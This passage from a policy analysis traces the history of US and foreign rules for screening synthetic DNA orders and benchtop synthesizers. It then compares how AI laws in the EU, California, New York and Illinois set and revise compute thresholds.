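Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a provider that does no screening. The policy asks agencies to apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds that it has no mechanism for achieving this. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that he hopes companies will extend screening to all their customers.

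Whether providers screen every order depends on whom they sell to. A provider with many university customers has to build the screening system anyway, and may find it simpler to run every order through it. One that sells only to private customers would pay for screening and gain nothing from the federal list. The funding condition may therefore work well on large providers and poorly on the rest. Someone planning harm does not need a federal grant, so the condition protects against attackers only through providers that choose to screen everyone.

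The policy also has narrower gaps. It excludes orders below 50 nucleotides, a cutoff Esvelt also criticised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it covers new synthesis machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

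A later president can also rewrite or drop the policy, as happened to its predecessor. The policy calls for a review at least every four years. This is firmer than the 2010 promise, which set no date, but missing a review has no evident consequence.

Only Congress can extend screening rules to every sale. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending on 12 November 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for their sponsors to merge them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

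The Initiative wants the merged bill to cover every provider, reseller and machine maker, whoever the buyer is. The Department of Commerce would have to issue binding rules within a year of the bill becoming law and review them every two years. Even if Congress acted in the first weeks of 2027, the department might not issue the rules until early 2028, more than 21 years after the advisory board asked for mandatory standards.

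Mandatory screening has fairly broad support. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, partly because firms that screen carefully now compete with rivals that skip the expense. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by anyone selling to American customers and check compliance through audits and adversarial tests. Congress has not yet agreed on a single text.

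Other governments are at a similar stage. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published screening guidance on 8 October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023 and covers the same groups: providers, resellers, users and machine makers. It is more specific about some routines, such as asking customers to update their details every 18 months, and users must assess the risks of any sequence that British law could treat as a harmful substance. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act would go further than either by writing screening duties into EU law, but it binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to spread abroad in the meantime because foreign providers want access to the US market. For now, that incentive applies only to foreign companies with federally funded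 American buyers, the customers the 2026 policy covers.

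## How have the rules treated machines that make DNA in the laboratory?

Most of the rules described so far depend on an order that the provider can check before making the DNA. With a benchtop synthesizer, users enter the sequence themselves and nobody outside the laboratory sees it. Rules for these machines therefore have to attach the check to the sale of the machine, the sale of its supplies, or the machine itself.

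The simplest check is at the sale, when the maker can ask who is buying and why. But the maker learns only who the buyer is, and only once, whereas a provider learns who the customer is and what they want each time they order. Students and visitors who never dealt with the maker may then use the machine for years, and the laboratory may eventually sell it or give it away.

Synthesizers use up chemicals, so a maker that sells the chemicals can check its customers again with each purchase, though it still doesn't find out what they are making. A check inside the machine covers each sequence, as a DNA provider's check does. For that to work, the list of sequences of concern has to stay current, and somebody outside the laboratory has to be able to confirm that the check is running. A built-in check also takes away some of the privacy that makes owning a machine attractive.

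### From an option in 2007 to a requirement in 2026

George Church proposed licensing DNA synthesis machines in 2004 but gave little detail. The Venter Institute's 2007 study, *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*, treated the machines' owners as a separate point where the government could step in. Under its three options, from least to most strict, owners would have to register their machines, hold a licence to own one, or hold a licence both to own one and to buy the chemicals and services that go with it.

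HHS took up none of these in 2010. It had addressed its 2009 draft to companies that sell double-stranded DNA, and it kept that scope in the final version. The guidance therefore didn't cover benchtop machines, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA isn't selling any, and the machines of the time made short single strands, which HHS had left out.

Interest revived as a new generation of machines approached the market. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points to a January 2020 report by the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative with recommendations specifically for benchtop synthesizers.

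In its 2023 guidance, HHS counted floor-standing synthesizers as benchtop equipment if the maker sells them for researchers to use within their own institution. It recommended that makers check every buyer, confirm that the machine suits the buyer's needs, and sell only to customers who can restrict it to legitimate users. It also recommended that institutions limit access to people with a legitimate need, for example through validated user accounts, and that central facilities running the machine for other people check whoever receives a sequence of concern.

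HHS also recommended that makers build screening into their machines, to the same standard as a provider's, so that the machine checks every sequence against a current database before synthesis starts. It recommended that outsiders be able to verify that the check is up to date, and that a report go out in real time when a user enters a sequence of concern. Because a collected list of harmful sequences would be useful to an attacker, HHS advised makers against storing one on the machine in a form that users could extract.

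ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the guidance states that following it is voluntary. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (Sharkey, Lekveishvili and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author was the department's contact person for the guidance, adds that some of the guidance's recommendations are best practices to work towards as soon as practical.

The 200-nucleotide screening length weakened the built-in check further, because the machines on sale in 2023 could not reliably make longer strands. Until the length fell to 50, a machine built exactly to the guidance would have had almost nothing to screen, although HHS also gave broader advice to consider whether a customer's short pieces might fit together.

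Under the 2024 framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy benchtop machines only from makers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's summary. Makers had to keep track of legitimate use, including when a machine passed to a new user, and to build in screening from 13 October 2026, according to the Center for Health Security's material for companies (2024). They also had to report suspicious orders for equipment, according to the Center's overview of the policies.

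The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that the May 2025 order to revise or replace the framework created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. The date for built-in screening then passed three weeks before the replacement appeared, so the framework never regulated much beyond the sale of the machines.

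Under the stricter 2026 policy, a machine must refuse any job that a NIST-verified screener has not authorised, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A sequence entered at the bench therefore needs clearance from an outside party, much as it would if the researcher had ordered it from a provider. Makers do not need to develop the screening themselves, since companies can meet the supplier requirements individually or jointly, according to CITI Program. As with DNA orders, the requirement applies only to federally funded buyers.

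The rule allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories will have good reasons to keep a machine off the network, such as protecting a company's unpublished designs. But a machine working offline can't get approval from an outside screener, so a broad exception would bring back much of the original problem. How strict the rule will be therefore depends a good deal on standards that NIST has yet to write.

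The first requirement took effect in April 2025, almost 21 years after Church's proposal. Its replacement should be in full force in October 2027, 23 years after the proposal and 20 years after the 2007 study.

Those figures make the government look slower than it was. The machines of 2004 made short strands and needed a trained operator, so building a check into each one would have added little security at the time. The wait is nearly eight years if counted from the January 2020 recommendations, when the newer machines were close to market. Specialists worry most about a machine that makes gene-length DNA automatically, which may not exist yet. If the first 5,000-base-pair machine appears in September 2028, as IFP's forecasters expected, and NIST keeps to its schedule, the requirement will have been in force for about a year by then. No other part of American screening policy has taken effect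 before the technology it covers arrived.

(That comparison flatters the policy a little. Sentinel Bio also wants to secure the machines that make short strands, and laboratories already have those.)

### Machines already in use

The 2026 policy covers only new machines, so laboratories can keep their old ones. This limit is one of Gigi Gronvall's objections to the policy. According to 王's account of *Science*'s reporting, the policy encourages makers to offer trade-in or buy-back schemes but does not require them.

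Earlier documents had more to offer on this point, though little of it was binding.

| Year | Document | Provision for machines already in use | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Venter Institute study | Register or license the owners | Options only |
| 2010 | HHS guidance | None | – |
| 2023 | HHS guidance | Institutions limit access to legitimate users; makers check buyers of sole-use supplies | Voluntary |
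| 2024 | OSTP framework | Makers check buyers of sole-use supplies | Condition of federal funding, since replaced |
| 2026 | National policy | Trade-in or buy-back schemes | Encouraged |

Sole-use supplies are chemicals that only the machine's maker sells and that have no other common use. In both 2023 and 2024, the check on these supplies applied even if the customer had bought the machine before the rule existed. This is a good way to reach older machines, because their owners must return to the maker whenever supplies run out. The check doesn't cover machines that run on ordinary laboratory chemicals, and extending it to them would mean checking many customers who have nothing to do with DNA synthesis.

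If Gronvall's description is right, the 2026 policy is much stricter than the 2024 framework on new machines and weaker on old ones. CITI Program writes that the policy will supersede the relevant portions of the 2023 guidance once it is fully in force. Those portions may include the advice that institutions control access to their older machines, which matters to anyone running a shared facility.

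Drew Endy, who co-wrote the 2007 study, and Kevin Esvelt defend the policy in the same coverage. Endy welcomes the move to verified screening, and Esvelt says that the government has at least begun to act and that misusing DNA will become harder. Neither addresses Gronvall's point about the old machines.

There is a reasonable case for exempting existing machines, though. If gene-length machines are still to come, the exempt machines mostly make short strands or join ready-made ones. Many need a skilled operator and so offer little to a novice. The government also has no list of owners, so imposing a duty on them would start with a long search. It may make sense to spend NIST's limited money on the machines that laboratories will be buying in the 2030s.

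How far this holds depends on how long the machines last and how quickly sales grow. If a machine lasts ten years and laboratories buy the same number every year, half the machines in use five years after the rule starts will be older than the rule. If sales double every two years, the share will be about 15 percent. Nobody publishes the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth. A falling share is only partly reassuring, since somebody planning harm needs just one machine. An old machine can also become more dangerous as methods of building long DNA from short pieces improve.

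Owners also pass on old machines. In 2023 HHS asked them to check anyone they passed a synthesizer to, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, but that too was only advice. Federal agencies such as HHS and the Department of Agriculture can donate or sell laboratory equipment they no longer need. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, covers such equipment in general and concludes that the government needs to address the biosecurity risks of these transfers.

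A rule that applies only to new sales doesn't cover what people already own, whether that is a synthesizer or a downloaded copy of an AI model. A rule on supplies can cover old equipment for as long as it needs them. A rule on possession covers all of it, but officials must first find the owners. American law already regulates possession of select agents, and the 2007 options would have extended something like that approach to synthesizers. Registration would have been easiest early on, when there were fewer owners to find, and officials could now use the register to see how large the problem is.

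Current plans focus mostly on companies. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because this target counts sellers, the industry could meet it even if every older machine still lacked screening.

The Senate bill, S. 3741, would go somewhat further than the 2026 policy. According to the copy on Congress Docket, an unofficial site, its definition covers anyone who produces, distributes or sells synthesis equipment to people in the United States, including resellers. Read literally, that would include a dealer in used machines, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. A laboratory that kept its old machine would be outside the definition.

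## Why did the rules fall behind, and what kept up?

The officials who chose voluntary guidance in 2007 expected it to be easy to revise. HHS could legally change any of it without a vote in Congress, but it then left the text unchanged for thirteen years.

About eight of those years passed before the government began a review. The review then lay dormant for roughly two more, and the revision took a little over three. The first time, HHS had gone from a draft to final guidance in under eleven months. There was too little public comment to explain the difference. Sharkey and colleagues count 15 replies in 2020 and 26 in 2022, for a total of 299 pages. Getting agencies to agree probably took much of the time, and the pandemic probably slowed the work too, since the HHS office in charge also handles public health emergencies.

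The eight idle years are the largest part of the delay. Few people have a reason to push for changes to voluntary guidance. A provider that thinks the guidance is out of date can do more or less than it recommends. An agency that doesn't enforce a rule has no inspectors reporting gaps in it and no companies suing over it. After the Venter Institute's 2015 study, agencies met its representatives to discuss an update, but Epstein and colleagues found no concerted effort until 2018. The study's finding that most providers were complying may have made an update look less urgent.

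The officials were right to worry about legislation, though. Congress wrote the 85 percent line for the smallpox virus into law in 2004, and it is still in the criminal code even though the advisory board advised repealing it.

### A review with no date

The 2010 review clause set no date and named no event or measurement that would start a review. The price of gene-length DNA fell by more than nine-tenths between 2010 and 2017 without prompting one. It took a single striking experiment, the Canadian horsepox work, to do that. Sharkey and colleagues date HHS's first working group on the subject to 2017, the year the Canadian team announced its result, and the White House review followed in 2018. A price that falls by a third every year doesn't make headlines the way such an experiment does, although it probably did as much to change who could order genes.

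A deadline alone would not have kept the rules current. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a replacement for the screening framework by August 2025 and a strategy for extending screening beyond federally funded research by November 2025. Neither document had appeared when Epstein and colleagues published their history in June 2026. But a missed deadline is at least visible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative could state that the 2026 policy came 15 months late, whereas nobody could have said how late the 2010 review was.

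### What a false alarm costs

Providers told HHS in 2020 that screening cost them about $15 an order. The figure had stayed flat for years while DNA got cheaper, and most of it paid for somebody with a doctorate in bioinformatics to look at flagged sequences. Carlson's prices are per base, and a gene of 1,000 base pairs has 2,000 bases, so such a gene cost about $700 in 2010 (at 35 cents a base) and $40 in 2017 (at 2 cents). The same $15 check therefore rose from about 2 percent of the price of one such gene to more than a third. (This is rough, since many orders contain several genes.)

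A shorter screening length produces more alarms, so each proposal to cut it meant that providers would have to spend more while their margins were shrinking. That is probably one reason HHS dropped the 20-nucleotide threshold from its 2022 draft and gave providers three years to get to 50. It may also explain why the 2020 replies are hard to summarize. Epstein and colleagues, who include Sharkey, describe broad consensus for 40 to 50 base pairs. Sharkey and colleagues had earlier found no clear consensus on the best length, because some respondents thought 200 was sufficient and wanted a cost-benefit analysis before any change. With only 15 replies, both descriptions may be fair.

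Companies had argued about this cost before any guidance existed. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automated check against a preselected but continually updated list of sequences, with no human expert involved. The check would have been faster and cheaper, but critics objected that it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months.

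Length was part of the problem, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, providers traced most of the extra cost to housekeeping genes. An organism needs these genes for its ordinary functions, and they do no particular harm even when they come from a dangerous pathogen. The 2010 guidance let providers ignore them, but someone had to recognise them first. An agreed list of the sequences that matter would have saved more expert time than any choice of length.

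### No agreed list of dangerous sequences

In 2006 the government's advisory board reported that scientists did not agree on how to identify sequences linked to select agents. Seventeen years later, HHS acknowledged in its new guidance that a full database of harmful sequences "may not yet exist or may not yet be fully developed".

More recent attempts have met the same difficulty. In *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, a group of specialists sorted pathogen genes by whether a screener should flag them, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They blamed the disagreements on unclear regulatory wording, made worse by scientific uncertainty. In 2024, industry specialists set up a permanent body for this work, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. By mid-2026 it had published a roadmap but no standards or test sets.

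Specialists disagree less than this history suggests. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues gave developers of screening tools a blinded set of sequences that NIST had labelled according to current recommendations. Every tool caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly. When a tool disagreed with a NIST label, it was usually the only one that did, because it used a different definition of a sequence of concern or a different search method. Specialists therefore mostly agree about regulated pathogens and disagree about sequences outside the regulated lists.

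Scientific uncertainty is a good explanation for why HHS waited until October 2023 to look beyond regulated pathogens, as commenters had asked it to do in January 2010. But it doesn't explain well why the funding condition that the advisory board proposed in 2006 took 18 years to appear in a framework. In 2010, the government could have used the lists it already had and told grantees to buy only from providers that followed its guidance.

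### Work that stopped halfway

The record only partly supports blaming elections for the rest of the delay. The 2018 review lapsed in the middle of a presidential term, and the published histories do not explain why. The revision that began in August 2020 under President Trump continued under President Biden and reached a final text.

A change of administration stopped work in 2025, even though both administrations supported screening. The funding condition came from Biden's order on artificial intelligence, so Trump's revocation of that order put the condition in doubt, as Mehta and Hopkins point out. NIST had been working with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a research association, on a standard guide for providers. A draft came out in February 2025, as an annex to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a few weeks after the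 order that had asked for it was revoked. The May order then suspended the framework the guide was meant to support. Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who no longer knew which federal document applied to them.

Mehta and Hopkins add that staff and budget cuts at HHS stalled important biosecurity work, though they don't say how much of it concerned DNA screening. Staffing could hold up the new policy too. 王 writes that Kevin Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

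The recent delays came despite growing federal interest in screening. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. But the 18 include five bills, two letters from members of Congress, and several strategies and reports, and very few changed what a provider had to do.

### What moved faster

Some companies were screening orders before the government had given any advice. Blue Heron Biotech, an American gene maker, agreed after the anthrax letters of 2001 to test a program that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. In 2006 it and six other firms formed a consortium to harmonise their checks. A year later this led to a way for companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive,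 leaving its work unfinished.

Its successor has lasted. Five manufacturers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and a shared screening protocol on 19 November 2009, eight days before HHS published its draft guidance. When HHS finished the guidance in 2010, some people in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. The consortium has revised its protocol three times since.

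| Date | Version | Main content or change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2009 | 1 | Compare every order with pathogen and general databases; an expert reviews matches; keep records for eight years |
| November 2017 | 2 | Shared database of regulated pathogens, updated every year and drawing on several countries' lists |
| May 2020 | 2.1 | Screen mixed pools of short strands |
| September 2024 | 3 | Match the 2023 guidance and the 2024 framework |

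The protocol did not change much faster than the guidance. Its first revision took eight years, and the 2024 version followed the government's lead. The consortium was not ahead at all on order length. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) described its members as screening double-stranded orders of more than 200 base pairs, although HHS had dropped that minimum in 2010.

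The database changed faster because members must update it every year and can do so without renegotiating the protocol. This works only if someone does the updating. The consortium also had two sets of test sequences for checking new members' screening, and *Workshop Report Testing Sequence Screening* describes both as "significantly out of date".

Developers built new screening software without waiting for either text. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started SecureDNA, a free automated screening system designed to produce few false alarms. It encrypts the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences, so neither side has to reveal its data. IBBIS, the Geneva body that mapped the world's providers, offers a free open-source program that grew out of a 2020 proposal. Free tools matter most to small providers, which can least afford to pay a specialist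 $15 an order.

In October 2025, scientists from Microsoft, several DNA and screening companies and IBBIS reported that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening software, and that a patch caught all but 3 percent of them on a second attempt. Vendors could install the patch without waiting for an agency to amend a rule. NIST's experiments on harmless proteins, run with Microsoft and the provider Twist Bioscience, give some further reassurance, since AI designs that kept a protein's predicted shape did not always keep its function.

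NIST's testing is the clearest case of a government body keeping pace. NIST began monthly tests for providers in August 2025, the month the White House missed its deadline, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Each provider marks 1,000 sequences as suspicious or not, and NIST's partners score the answers on 400 of them, half dangerous and half harmless. To pass, a provider must catch more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and label more than 75 percent correctly overall. In the results to July 2026, the median provider caught 96.75 percent of the dangerous sequences and labelled 97.88 percent correctly overall.

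The second pass mark is lenient. A provider could wrongly flag nearly half of the harmless sequences and still meet it, if the figure covers only the 400 scored answers. The median result is far better, so the typical participant isn't passing by flagging everything. But participation was voluntary, and providers that don't screen had no reason to sign up.

The test also uses the old threshold, with sequences 200 base pairs long. In October 2026 NIST was still developing a set that goes down to 50, the length its verified screeners will have to handle under the November policy. An international standard for gene-length DNA, which NIST helped write, had already adopted the 50-base-pair threshold in 2024.

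### Did the delay do any harm?

Some people think the slow pace did little harm. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that screening requirements are largely performative, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Large providers were screening anyway, and even IFP accepts that no known biological weapon has been built from synthetic DNA.

Most of the evidence on large providers supports this view. The Venter Institute found compliance to be pervasive in 2015. The signers of a June 2026 open letter in the trade publication GEN, who all favour a mandate, wrote that many of the largest companies already screen and record orders voluntarily. Researchers who interviewed 18 companies for a 2024 study found that the companies treated every order as potentially dangerous until it had passed their checks. They also found that the sensitivity of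 those checks varied from company to company, and blamed the lack of standard oversight.

Screening is worse among small providers, and there is less data on it. Mehta and Hopkins describe these providers' screening in 2024 as inconsistent, and Zakaria and colleagues could identify screening at only 69 of about 700 companies. Nobody has published a full survey, and supporters of screening may not want a detailed one. One of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is for policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which providers might let an order through.

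Two tests give evidence of how well voluntary screening works. In May 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 providers, 12 of them members of the industry consortium, were willing to fill disguised orders connected with the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent. The consortium called the study misleading, saying the companies knew the orders came from people linked to well-known laboratories and had done their checks correctly. In 2025 NIST placed 12 orders for harmless material that included fragments of viral genomes. Providers followed up with NIST in some way before delivering nine of the orders. They did not for the other three, in some cases perhaps because they recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

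The consortium's objection is reasonable, and it applies to NIST's orders too. Neither test therefore shows how these companies would have handled an order from a stranger, which is the case screening exists for. The absence of known attacks doesn't settle the question either.

Opinion among specialists has shifted towards compulsory rules. In 2010 Gigi Gronvall welcomed the voluntary guidance as adaptable and cheap, and urged the government to resist calls for anything stricter, but in 2021 she testified in favour of Maryland's bill to make certification compulsory.

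The sceptics seem right about the text of the guidance. If HHS had revised it in 2015, the companies most likely to follow the new version would have been those already screening. The rest could have ignored it, as they could ignore the old one, and someone turned away by a careful provider needs to find only one company that doesn't screen. Any harm from the delay therefore more likely came from the long wait for a binding condition than from the thirteen years without a new edition.

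## How do compute thresholds in AI law work, and who can change them?

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which tied research grants to DNA screening, also set a compute threshold for AI. Any company using more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days.

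These numbers were meant to be temporary. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define better ones, after consulting other departments, and then to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since copied 10^26 into laws that only their legislatures can change.

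None of these laws copied the biological threshold. The three state laws apply only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The European Union's rules have a similar restriction. A model trained only on genomes, like the Evo models that helped researchers design new viruses, would probably fall outside all four laws no matter how much compute it took to train.

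### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and uses it differently. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with what it calls systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because proving this for each model would be slow, the Commission, the EU's executive, presumes it under *Article 51* for any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

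A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise it to submit benchmark results and details of the model's design to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Evidence of safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards a capable model as a risk that needs managing even if its safeguards are good. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

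The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. Another criterion is reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

The Commission can learn about models above the threshold much more easily than about models below it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25, and is expected to estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts. Nobody has to report a model that stays below the threshold. To find a small model with unusual abilities, the Commission depends on its own staff, public information or an alert from its scientific panel of independent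 experts.

The 2025 guidelines also explain which compute to count, in far more detail than any of the American texts. In general, a developer counts all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities. That includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training, often for a particular use) and the production of private synthetic data (training material that an AI model has generated). If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, or research that only taught its staff to train models more efficiently.

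There are two accepted ways to estimate the total. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average fraction of that speed they achieve. For a model that used 200,000 hours of A100 time, at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and half of that in practice, the answer is about 10^23 FLOP. The other works for a common type of language model and needs no information about chips:

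compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, the fragments of text it reads, takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Such estimates may be wrong by up to 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have slightly exceeded 10^25. That matters little if the threshold is only a first filter.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. Above it, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, as general-purpose. The developer of such a model has lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

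The Commission first suggested 10^22 for the lower threshold, then raised it to 10^23 in the final text, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

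### One number and a revenue test in three states

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define it in almost the same words. None of the three laws mentions synthetic data, so a developer close to the threshold has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate it.

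A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

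The heavier duties start at a second threshold, which covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These "large frontier developers" must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

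With the revenue test, a legislature could lower the compute threshold as methods improve and still put the expensive duties on rich companies, so it would have less need to raise the threshold to spare small firms.

The drawback is that the risk from a model doesn't depend on its maker's income. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and have only the basic duties. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. In New York and Illinois, the fines for missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company above 10^26 has legal duties there, but the penalty clauses set no fine for ignoring them.

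New York originally measured spending instead. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model had to pass 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, and its developer had to have spent over $100 million on compute in total. An amendment replaced these tests with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

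A fixed sum buys more compute every year, so the $100 million test would have covered only larger and larger training runs, even if nobody amended the law. With the revenue test, the compute threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

The amended New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, checked in November 2026, still gives both the 10^26 and $500 million figures. Illinois will require large developers to register from the same day and to publish their frameworks from 2028. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so basing a company elsewhere would do little to avoid them.

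### Why compute, and what critics object to

Lawmakers wanted a measure that developers could apply to their own models in advance. According to the AI Act's preamble, developers can know beforehand whether they will cross the threshold because training a large model takes long planning, including setting aside the chips. The Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, and that nobody could precisely list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Under California's law, officials should prefer future definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, and compute does well on all three.

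Large training runs are also hard to hide. By the Commission's method and its figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 26,000 chips running for three months. A company could not easily buy, house and power that many without suppliers and electricity firms noticing. But runs get easier to hide as chips improve, and Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already takes only 2,600 chips for the same period.

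Sara Hooker argues against compute thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because developers also improve models with better data, further training after the main run and extra compute when the model is in use. She also found little evidence for the specific numbers governments had chosen. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends that the thresholds change over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

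The AI Act fits Heim and Koessler's view that compute should only be a first filter. A developer above the threshold can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can add a model below it. Under the state laws, a developer cannot exempt a model above 10^26 by showing that it is harmless, and no official can add a dangerous one below that threshold.

Still, the state laws require fairly little of companies above the compute threshold. Each company's risk framework must explain how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The compute threshold therefore determines which companies must set capability thresholds, and the companies decide where to set them. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, and their reply to Hooker seems good enough for models above the compute threshold. Her objection still applies to models below it, which nobody in the three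 states has to examine.

The Commission has conceded part of her argument. In its 2025 guidelines, it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", keeps it as the most suitable option for now, and promises to look for alternatives that smaller companies could also use.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on what training compute totals leave out. *Beyond Training* found that one gap is the compute used to run a finished model. A company can therefore make the same model more capable by using more compute when running it, without changing its training total.

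Distillation creates a similar gap on the training side. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed that clause, and neither California nor Illinois has one. In Europe, a developer counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute that trained the larger model.

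This matters more when a different company makes the small model, because the law then treats it like any other model of its size. If one company makes both models, the larger one already brings the company under the law. New York's first version shows that lawmakers can write a rule for distillation, but officials would need some way to find out which models a developer had distilled.

Hooker's complaint that governments had not settled what to count now applies less to Europe, where the guidelines give worked examples. But the Commission warns that its list of what developers may leave out could change with the technology. The American statutes cover the question in a single sentence.

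### Who can move the numbers

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Who can change it | Required review | Evidence to consider | Changed so far? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequences | Secretary of Commerce | "Regular", no date | Not specified | No, then revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | "When necessary", no date | Better algorithms, more efficient hardware | Not by April 2026 |
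| EU guidelines | 10^23 for general-purpose models | Commission alone | "As soon as it becomes necessary" | Developers' experience, court rulings, technology, the market | Up from 10^22 in the draft |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature | Every year, first by 1 January 2027 | Technology, scientific literature, standards, federal rules, public input | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Legislature | Yearly report from 2028 | Not specified | No, though revenue replaced compute cost |
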